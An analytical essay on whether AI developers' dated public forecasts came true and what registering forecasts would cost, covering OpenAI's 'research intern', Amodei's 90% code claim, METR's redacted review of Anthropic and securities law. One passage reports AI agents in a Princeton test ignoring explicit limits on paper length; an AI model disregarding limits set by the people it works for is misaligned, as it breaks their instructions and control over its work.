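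## What happened when developers' public forecasts came due?

Developers have registered very few forecasts, but their executives often make predictions with dates in interviews, livestreams and advice to governments. None of the predictions below came with a rule for deciding whether it had come true, or with an outside judge.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
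| OpenAI will have an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI | Declared met |
| AI will write 90% of "the code" (Dario Amodei, Anthropic) | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Amodei, with outsiders disagreeing | Missed on most readings |
| "Powerful AI" will emerge (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Nobody named | Open, but well behind schedule |
| 10% chance that Grok 5 will be AGI (Elon Musk, xAI) | October 2025 | When Grok 5 comes out | Nobody named | No accepted verdict |
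| OpenAI will have an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Nobody named | Not yet due |

### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set dates for two goals. Harvey's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025) reported them as an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, said the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken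 the measurements and published the result itself.

A goal defined that way would be hard to miss. "Can carry out" sets no success rate, so an agent that finishes one three-day task in ten might qualify. "Under human direction" sets no limit on how much help the agent gets. OpenAI disclosed that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't contradict the claim, since human interns need help too. But these tasks take a day at most, and the definition mentions tasks of a few days.

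Much of the other evidence measured how heavily staff used the agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs for three days raises it by the same amount whether or not it produces anything useful.

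The second edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, gave more useful numbers. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The October rate was thus about 11 percentage points lower for tasks twice as long. If it kept falling by that much with each doubling, agents would complete about 13% of three-day tasks on their own. This crude extrapolation suggests that OpenAI's claim is true if it means that its agents sometimes complete such tasks, but false if it means that they usually do, as readers might expect of an intern.

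The averages also combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reported. For example, if half the tasks were monitoring and half were writing this code, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 80% of tasks, the overall rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

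OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents highly. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The question was hypothetical and came from their employer, but the nearly unanimous answer is still some evidence that the agents are worth more to them than an ordinary intern.

### Sixteen minutes or three days

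In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the same OpenAI data to argue that AI is far less capable at real work than popular forecasts imply. He estimated that agents could succeed 80% of the time on tasks up to about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which had published a similar chart. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for tools that failed and researchers who set ambiguous or impossible tasks.

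Naam compared these lengths with what METR's time horizons would predict. METR hadn't measured the newest models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's general capability index. The estimate was nearly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's real figure. The original AI 2027 scenario's forecast was more than 100 times the real figure. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

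Part of the gap was expected. METR times generally skilled people, and an expert who knows the field and the code may finish the same task up to ten times faster. Benchmark tasks also have to be gradable by computer, which excludes a lot of messy work. Naam accepts both points and says the forecasters did their best before real data existed, but he thinks the gap is too big for these reasons to explain fully.

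But the choice of an 80% success rate matters a lot. On OpenAI's unadjusted figures, agents succeed about half the time on tasks of a little over two hours. The same agents can therefore handle 16 minutes, two hours or three days of work, depending on whether they must succeed usually, half the time or occasionally. A researcher who can check the result quickly and try again may find an agent that fails half the time very useful, while 80% may be too low for someone who wants to leave it running overnight. OpenAI's definition of an intern doesn't specify a success rate, so both its announcement and Naam's criticism can be accurate.

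Naam could make this argument only because OpenAI published its success rates month by month, and he credits the company for doing so. He used hardly any data from Anthropic, which had released much less. OpenAI also changed its method between September and November. The change may well have improved the estimates, but without a registry entry from October 2025 specifying the method, a judge would have had to decide which one counted.

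### The next date

OpenAI's description of its second goal has changed. In June 2026 the company predicted that by March 2028 systems could design and train their successors with little human involvement. In September it said the automated researcher would "work under human supervision" to advance AI. A system that needs a person to approve every experiment could meet the September description but not the June one.

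An outside test suggests that agents were still far from doing open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a team based at Princeton gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned them based on poor data. They also spent less than half of their budget for model use and ignored explicit limits on paper length.

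Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. The test doesn't refute the intern claim, because OpenAI promised only well-defined tasks. It is more relevant to the 2028 forecast, since a researcher has to decide which ideas to pursue. By OpenAI's account, people still came up with nearly all the ideas. Staff who worked on pre-training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher interviewed had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

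OpenAI might also choose to miss the date. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki was calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily when OpenAI announced the intern. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. It gave the date in a livestream without allowing for such a change of plan, so it would have to explain the miss afterwards.

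Not all of OpenAI's dated forecasts were too bold. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In 2026, OpenAI's models solved open mathematics problems, and Pachocki calls those results groundbreaking. If he is right, the forecast was about two years too cautious, but nobody can score it properly because OpenAI didn't define "very small."

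### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his best-known forecast in March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He expected that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. He gave a number and a date for the first part, but didn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as code. The second part can't be wrong, because "may" allows for any outcome.

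People who checked the forecast in autumn 2025 got very different answers depending on how they read it. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, which graded the forecast "F" on the basis of industry surveys. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted only Anthropic's code, which he considered the charitable reading. His estimates are in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

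| What counts as "the code" | Share written by AI, autumn 2025 | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Code that reaches production, across the industry | 20% to 25% | Claude |
| All code, across the industry | About 40% | Claude |
| Lines merged into Anthropic's codebase | About 50% | Greenblatt |
| Any useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once | Closer to 90% than 50% | Greenblatt |

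Both sets of estimates are uncertain. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, and Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. But no plausible correction would raise the figures in the first three rows to 90%.

Amodei judged the forecast differently. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, though only the top of that range would meet the forecast. The following month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied "on many teams" and "not uniformly". News outlets reported the "absolutely true" remark. Greenblatt thinks that only a minority of teams had reached 90%.

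Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. If the true figure was below 90%, the forecast had still not come true at Anthropic eight months after its deadline. But AI's share of the code had grown, and Amodei was closer than anyone who expected in March 2025 that it would stay low. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months.

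Greenblatt interpreted the forecast as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, so this miss alone is weak evidence about Amodei's judgement. Greenblatt was more troubled that Amodei claimed success and didn't clearly correct the record.

Even if the forecast had clearly come true, outsiders would have learned less from it than they might think. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, so its share of the code can rise much faster than the amount of useful work. Greenblatt guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. One reader objected that good engineers still check what they merge, and said that a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising. Scoring the forecast wouldn't help settle their disagreement about the productivity gain, which is what most people would want to know.

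### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic's larger forecast exists in several versions. In a March 2025 blog post about its advice to the US government, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The advice said only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post attributed its version to an essay by Amodei, but according to Redwood Research the essay is weaker than both: it says such systems might come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. A reader could take the first version as a chance of more than 50% and the last as perhaps 25%.

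Amodei's essay describes powerful AI at length, but the description is hard to test. Powerful AI would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and work alone for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. In late 2025 Greenblatt turned this into abilities that people could check. Powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the research that people can do remotely for any one company in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. He would consider the forecast clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

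To avoid waiting that long, Greenblatt worked backwards from a system that finishes training in March 2027. He took the timeline of the AI 2027 scenario, compressed it to about 60% of its length, and listed what should happen along the way:

| Date | What AI should be able to do inside the company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Complete most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Complete most tasks that take two weeks |
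| September 2026 | Complete most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Meet the full description of powerful AI |

These steps are Greenblatt's. Anthropic never endorsed them, but it also published none of its own. It could say that it expected slow progress and then a sudden breakthrough, in which case missing the early steps would be weak evidence against its forecast.

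OpenAI's data suggest that the industry is far behind this timeline. In October 2026 its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, so they hadn't reached the March step seven months after its date. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counts many kinds of research task, while Greenblatt's early steps concern engineering. Anthropic may also be ahead of OpenAI, and METR's investigation of Anthropic concluded that AI was speeding up the company's progress. But Anthropic would be on schedule only if its agents could complete months of work while a close rival's failed at most day-long tasks, which seems very unlikely. Naam also describes Anthropic as expecting that AI will soon double the company's pace of progress, which is far short of AI doing all the research.

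Greenblatt's own expectations have held up better on real work than on benchmarks. He expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 step, and OpenAI's agents are somewhat short of that. He also wrote that METR's trend pointed to a three-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had already reached about four hours early in the year.

Time horizons can't settle the later steps because the tests behind them can't show whether an agent would finish a job that takes months. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take them.

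Anthropic's forecast is formally still open, but only an enormous jump would now make it come true. Redwood Research's Greenblatt put the chance at about 6% when he wrote. Replying to comments on LessWrong, he added that his steps would require time horizons to double in less than a month, while he expected doubling to take five and a half months. One commenter suspected that Anthropic no longer held the view strongly and would either revise it or quietly stop mentioning it. A registry that lists overdue forecasts would prevent a developer from quietly dropping one.

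### Grok 5

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, is the only one of these forecasters who gave a probability. In October 2025 he wrote on X that the chance of xAI's Grok 5 model achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "10% and rising". AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

The post gave a number but no test for AGI and no judge, so it falls short of a proper forecast. The forecast was also tied to a model instead of a date. It can't come due until xAI releases something called Grok 5, and xAI chooses both the release date and the name.

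If Grok 5 isn't AGI, Musk's 10% forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. It would get the same score if the true chance had been one in a million. A longer record would only slowly show whether such forecasts were too high, because even if ten models each had a 10% chance, all ten would fall short 35% of the time. And if "rising" meant that Musk expected his estimate to keep going up, he should have given the higher figure straight away, since a forecast should already include any change the forecaster expects.

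### Goals and personal estimates

Developers can reasonably reply that they were sharing goals or personal views and never claimed to be making precise forecasts. Pachocki called OpenAI's dates "internal goals" when he presented them, and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". The public is better off knowing what a company is aiming for, even if the date is ambitious.

That defence is weaker than it looks in OpenAI's case. In the same remarks, which Redwood Research quotes, Pachocki said that OpenAI plans and organises itself around the dates. A company that allocates staff and computing power on the assumption that something will happen by 2028 must think it fairly likely, so it could state a probability alongside the goal. OpenAI also announced the intern as an achievement, so a goal it misses should count as a failure.

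"Personal estimate" describes Amodei's forecast about code quite well, since he was speaking on stage. Greenblatt similarly says that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, but he believes the specific claims in Anthropic's system cards. The phrase fits the forecast of powerful AI less well, because Anthropic published that forecast under its own name while advising a government on its AI policy. Officials could reasonably assume that the company had chosen the words carefully.

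Amodei has also defended his record more broadly, saying in a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced "about as I expected", "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin may be fair for a view formed many years earlier, but it would excuse almost any miss in a forecast about the next three to six months.

Developers can also help make their own forecasts come true. A company that wants AI to write 90% of its code can tell its engineers to use AI for everything, and Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's staff already used it more than was efficient, partly to learn how and partly to test their own product. OpenAI could choose which month to measure its intern and which tasks to count. Trying to reach a goal is legitimate, but the result then reflects effort and choice of measure as well as foresight, so outsiders learn little from it about whether a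 developer understands its next model.

The visible consequences of missed forecasts have been minor. Amodei's own company's chatbot gave him an "F" for his code forecast, and Greenblatt wrote a critical post about it. Anthropic went public about a year later, and nothing suggests that the missed forecast deterred investors. Executives who had made no forecasts got no such criticism, and Greenblatt worried that his post would encourage others to say nothing specific. He promised to make a special effort to praise chief executives who make meaningful short-term forecasts.

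He wanted Anthropic to make forecasts with clear criteria for the next three to twelve months, covering which software tasks AI would be able to do alone and how much it would speed up the company's engineers. If Anthropic had made one every six months from March 2025, outsiders would have had at least two results by the end of 2026 and could have used them to judge the early-2027 forecast.

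## What would disclosure cost developers?

Anthropic already forecasts how its future models will perform, and it showed some of those forecasts to METR in autumn 2026, when it let METR study how fast its research was moving. METR's list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes "forecasts of a future model's metrics". Depositing those forecasts in a registry would have taken little extra work. Deciding who gets to read them is harder for Anthropic, and its handling of METR's report is the best evidence so far of what a developer wants to keep private.

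### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon slow it down. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and the efficiency of its methods, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff. The unreleased models included three that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

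To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. It thought AI probably caused most of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not.

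The ratio depends a good deal on how one calculates it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's early scores understated its models. In a hypothetical case, if the index seemed to grow by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio would be 1.9. If the early growth was really 13 points a year, the ratio would be only about 1.5.

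Readers would want to see METR's other evidence before choosing between these figures, but most of it isn't public. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

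METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't weigh it for themselves or reconcile it with evidence from elsewhere. They have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal for a question this important. METR reported that its own view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, so someone who sees only part of the evidence might reach a confident conclusion that the rest would overturn.

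### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the day METR published. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He justifies the redactions by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but says the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

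The second reason is serious. If a developer discovers a way of using AI that doubles the pace of research, publishing it could double everyone's pace. But both are reasons to redact the same material, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a given redaction. McCandlish is also the company's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so the same person has to weigh the commercial interest and the safety case. An auditor could help by labelling each redaction "commercial", "safety" or "both" without revealing what was redacted.

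Anthropic did let METR publish the growth in benchmark scores, with points for unreleased models, and the months in which those models finished training. It cut METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, among other things. Broadly, the company let METR publish outcomes but not their causes. A registry mostly needs outcomes, such as a score, a loss or a threshold crossed, so Anthropic's redactions are weaker evidence against registration than they first appear. However, these outcomes were for models that already existed, and a forecast for a model that nobody has trained yet reveals more about a company's plans.

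McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering how fast the company is progressing and how it measures up to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities. Readers could use that analysis to check METR's conclusions only if it included some of the evidence that METR had to leave out.

### The public and private versions of one forecast

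In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, and METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

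The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was therefore a fair statement of Anthropic's best guess. But a reader might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and wouldn't learn that the company thought 2 was plausible. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

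Anthropic created this gap without redacting anything, by reporting only whether its uncertain estimate fell above or below a threshold. A registry could prevent this by requiring a probability. A statement such as "There is a 40% chance that the speed-up exceeds 2" (an invented figure) would be just as short and would reveal no research methods.

A report with no redactions can be just as hard to check as a heavily redacted one if it relies on evidence the public can't see. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized a survey of staff about their use of Anthropic's models, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could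 speed up research substantially before it fully automated the work. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, but the February report still relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public couldn't see.

Redactions can go too far even by a company's own standards. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it whether a draft of the August report misrepresented or over-redacted anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude objected to the complete removal of one incident, which it ranked among the most informative about whether the models were aligned, and said Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic published the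 criticism. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, but the suggestion is sound because a developer can often describe the kind of information it is withholding.

### What a rival could work out

The commercial objection is strongest where a rival could combine several figures. Suppose a rival's scaling law is the invented curve used earlier, L = 0.6 + 0.4 × C^-0.05, with C = 1 for its next run, so it expects a loss of 1.00. It then reads that another developer forecasts a loss of 0.97 on the same test text with the same computing power. The rival would need about 4.8 times as much computing power to reach 0.97 with its own methods, so it has learned roughly how far behind those methods are.

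The forecast loss alone would tell it much less, because the other developer might simply be planning a larger run. Coarse figures help too:

| What the developer registers | What the rival can infer about the developer's methods |
|---|---|
| Loss of 0.97, same computing power as the rival's run | Worth 4.8 times the rival's computing power |
| Loss of 0.97, one to three times the computing power | Worth between 1.6 and 4.8 times |
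| Loss of 0.96 to 0.98, same computing power | Worth between 2.8 and 8.2 times |
| Loss of 0.97, no figure for computing power | Very little |

Outside researchers such as Raschka want the same two numbers that competitors want, and for the same reason. A registry can't publish those numbers without also giving them to competitors.

The rival in the example knows the size of the lead but not how to close it, because it can't tell whether the gain came from data, the design of the network or something else. It might spend more on looking for the source, though, and a company that has spent years on a method would rather its competitors didn't know there was anything to find.

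Benchmark forecasts reveal less about methods and more about the product. If a developer publishes a forecast that its next model will improve a lot at long software tasks and hardly at all at biology, a rival can use it to decide where to compete. If the forecast includes a launch date, the rival can move its own launch earlier. Customers might also delay buying if they know a better model is four months away. That would matter a great deal to a hardware company, but it matters less to a developer that charges by the month or by the token, because its customers can switch to the new model the day it comes out.

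OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish its pre-training losses is evidence that some developers will accept part of this burden. But OpenAI had a reason to publish them, because Pachocki was proposing loss as a basis for industry limits. The figures also covered only finished models and left out their training compute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's choices look more similar than their contrasting headlines would suggest, since each company published results and withheld most of what would explain them.

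A partly sealed registry entry would let a developer make the same choice. Secrecy also becomes less valuable over time. A forecast that would help a rival in January may be nearly useless to it a year later, when the model has been on sale for months and anyone can test it.

### Speeding up rivals and feeding hype

Publishing a forecast might speed up the race between AI developers, even if the forecast reveals no methods. If one company registers a 60% chance that its next model will do most of a research engineer's work, its rivals may cut safety testing to keep up and investors may pay for bigger training runs, neither of which would happen if the forecast were secret.

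METR's report makes this argument harder to defend on Anthropic's behalf. Its main conclusion, that the company was progressing about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, is probably the part that would most encourage a rival to use AI more heavily in its own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. McCandlish's argument was about revealing the exact causes of the speed-up. If Anthropic was willing to disclose that it was moving twice as fast, it is hard to see why disclosing a range for one benchmark score would be much more dangerous.

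The effect also depends on what people would otherwise believe. Developers' executives already make exciting predictions in public. A registered forecast more modest than those predictions would reduce the excitement, and an equally bold one would at least include a probability and a date for checking it.

A figure creates hype more easily when nobody has to defend it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. METR found the company's progress only about twice as fast and described such self-reports as hard to interpret. A person could be 12 times faster at some tasks and still wait for experiments to finish, or could be wrong about how long the work would have taken without AI. But "twelve times as productive" is not subject to any scoring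 rule, and it makes a better headline than "1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8".

Scoring won't do much to discourage exaggeration in the short run. A company raising money this month may not care about a poor score next year, which is one reason to print its past scores beside each new forecast.

Developers may have the opposite worry, that candour will make them look reckless. A company that registers a 40% chance of crossing its cyberattack threshold invites bad coverage that it could avoid by registering nothing. The reception of Anthropic's August report offers some reassurance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming, but his opinion of the company improved moderately because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected it to reveal them all. However, he was unusually willing to read a 186-page report, and a journalist with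 less time might react differently.

### Telling attackers what is coming

A public forecast of a dangerous capability helps attackers as well as defenders prepare. Criminals who learn that a model will probably be able to find unknown software flaws by June could plan to misuse it on the day it is released. A foreign intelligence service might try to steal the model before then.

Early warning that a model could be misused helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers gain little from a published probability, because it contains no instructions and they can find out what the model does by trying it when it goes on sale. A hospital or water company may need months to update old systems, and a cyber agency has to hire people and set priorities.

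Theft is a stronger objection. A thief has a limited number of chances, and a public entry with a high probability and a training date could help them choose which model to steal while it was still inside the company. The risk is real enough to affect schedules, since better protection against theft was one reason for the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. But a serious intelligence service probably already assumes that the next large model from a leading developer is worth stealing. The exact dates of the training run would help it more than the probability would, and the public has little need for them, so an entry could give a broader period, such as "first half of 2027".

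The resolution rule may be the most hazardous part of an entry. A forecast about biological weapons can be scored only if someone specifies which tasks count, and a precise list could show an attacker which steps matter. The developer could publish the probability and the name of the threshold, but give the task list only to an auditor and a government agency. It could also publish a hash of the list so that nobody could change it unnoticed. Outsiders could then score the forecast, but they would have to trust the auditor's judgment that the tasks were reasonable.

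An auditor who stores such material becomes a target too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a credential for using public models (an API key), and in the other they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. An organisation that held every leading developer's sealed forecasts would be a much more attractive target. Each developer might therefore deposit its files with a different auditor, or the auditor could keep them on a machine with no network connection.

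### Staff time

METR's assessment gives a rough upper limit on how much labour a registry should require. It took about two and a half full-time METR staff just over eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Two Anthropic researchers also met METR frequently and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research, so their time is presumably hard to replace.

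METR was investigating a difficult causal question, though, and a registry entry needs only a few numbers that the developer should already have. Most of the work would be agreeing on the resolution rules, getting lawyers to approve the wording, and helping outsiders run the tests afterwards. The first entry might take someone several weeks, and later ones much less, because they would reuse most of the wording.

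The cost of disclosure is trivial for a company that spends enormous sums on a training run. Small laboratories have a stronger objection to the cost, but a registry can exempt developers that use less than a certain amount of training compute.

### Competition law

Competition law makes companies nervous about telling rivals their plans. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have sometimes treated an exchange of sensitive information as part of such an agreement. European regulators are especially wary of exchanges about future prices or quantities, because companies that know each other's intentions can stop competing without making an explicit deal.

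In AI, launch dates, prices and planned computing capacity come closest to that kind of information. A forecast loss or benchmark score is further from it but could still matter. If three developers each learned that the other two expected weak models next year, all three might feel free to work more slowly and keep prices high.

US antitrust agencies used to say they would generally not challenge surveys of competitors in health care that met certain conditions, and other industries relied on this guidance. The conditions included a third party to run the survey, data at least three months old, and at least five contributors, none accounting for more than 25% of any statistic. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023. Capability forecasts would not have qualified anyway, because they concern the future and there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess who had contributed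 what.

The risk is much smaller if each developer writes its forecast alone and either publishes it to everyone or gives it to an independent auditor. Customers, officials and critics benefit from a public forecast, so it doesn't look like a private channel between competitors. Rivals can't see a sealed forecast until it is old. The danger would come from developers meeting to discuss their forecasts before filing them, which a registry doesn't require. Pachocki's proposal for a shared limit on loss raises a harder legal problem, because competitors would have to agree on how good their products may become. Developers can register forecasts without accepting such a limit.

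### Securities law

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time in the United States has to file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if that statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Buyers don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

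If a company sells 100 million shares at $100 and the price falls to $70, buyers who still hold them could claim up to $3 billion, less any part of the fall that the company can prove had another cause. Lawyers would therefore rather keep a forecast of the next model out of the prospectus. American companies usually leave out profit forecasts for the same reason.

The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would need. A developer that forecasts a 10% chance of a costly delay is therefore in a strong position if its engineers believed that figure, but a weak one if their internal estimate was 40%.

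A sealed registry entry could be evidence for or against a developer, because it would be an unalterable, dated record of what the developer believed. It would protect an honest company from the accusation that it knew better, but give a dishonest one a reason not to register. It would also expose differences in wording between the public and private versions of an estimate, which lawyers for disappointed investors would look for.

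The "quiet period" restricts what a company can say around a share offering. The company may not offer its shares before it files, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, counts publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. After filing, the company must make its written offers through a prospectus that meets the legal requirements. Companies usually stay cautious until 25 days after the shares start trading, when dealers no longer have to supply the prospectus. A company that breaks the rules may have to refund buyers who return their shares, and the SEC may delay the offering.

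One of the SEC's exceptions, Rule 169, lets a company keep releasing the kinds of factual business information it has regularly published, if the information is meant for people such as customers and not for investors. The exception doesn't cover forecasts, so a developer about to list could probably keep publishing the results of old forecasts if it already did so regularly, but would have trouble adding new ones. Rule 168, the equivalent for companies that already report to the SEC, does cover forecasts that the company releases regularly. A developer that already published forecasts routinely would therefore have an easier time than one that started just before it sold more shares.

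Companies can still speak publicly during a quiet period. McCandlish was discussing the pace of Anthropic's research in public in early November, when KSL reported that the company planned to list later that month, and Amodei's post of 30 November fell within 25 days of the listing. But lawyers check what companies say about their technology during this period, and they would typically remove a numerical forecast of the next product.

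Listed companies normally rely for protection on Section 27A of the Securities Act, which was added by the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under this section, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what might make it wrong. The company is also protected if the investors can't prove that it knew the statement was false. The section doesn't protect a company listing for the first time, because it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering and covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC.

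The usual justification is that investors know least about a company when it first sells shares to the public. They have no past public forecasts to compare with results, so the law gives the company more reason to be careful. A scored record from before the listing would supply some of that history, but Congress made no exception for companies that have one. Courts can still take specific warnings into account under an older, judge-made doctrine.

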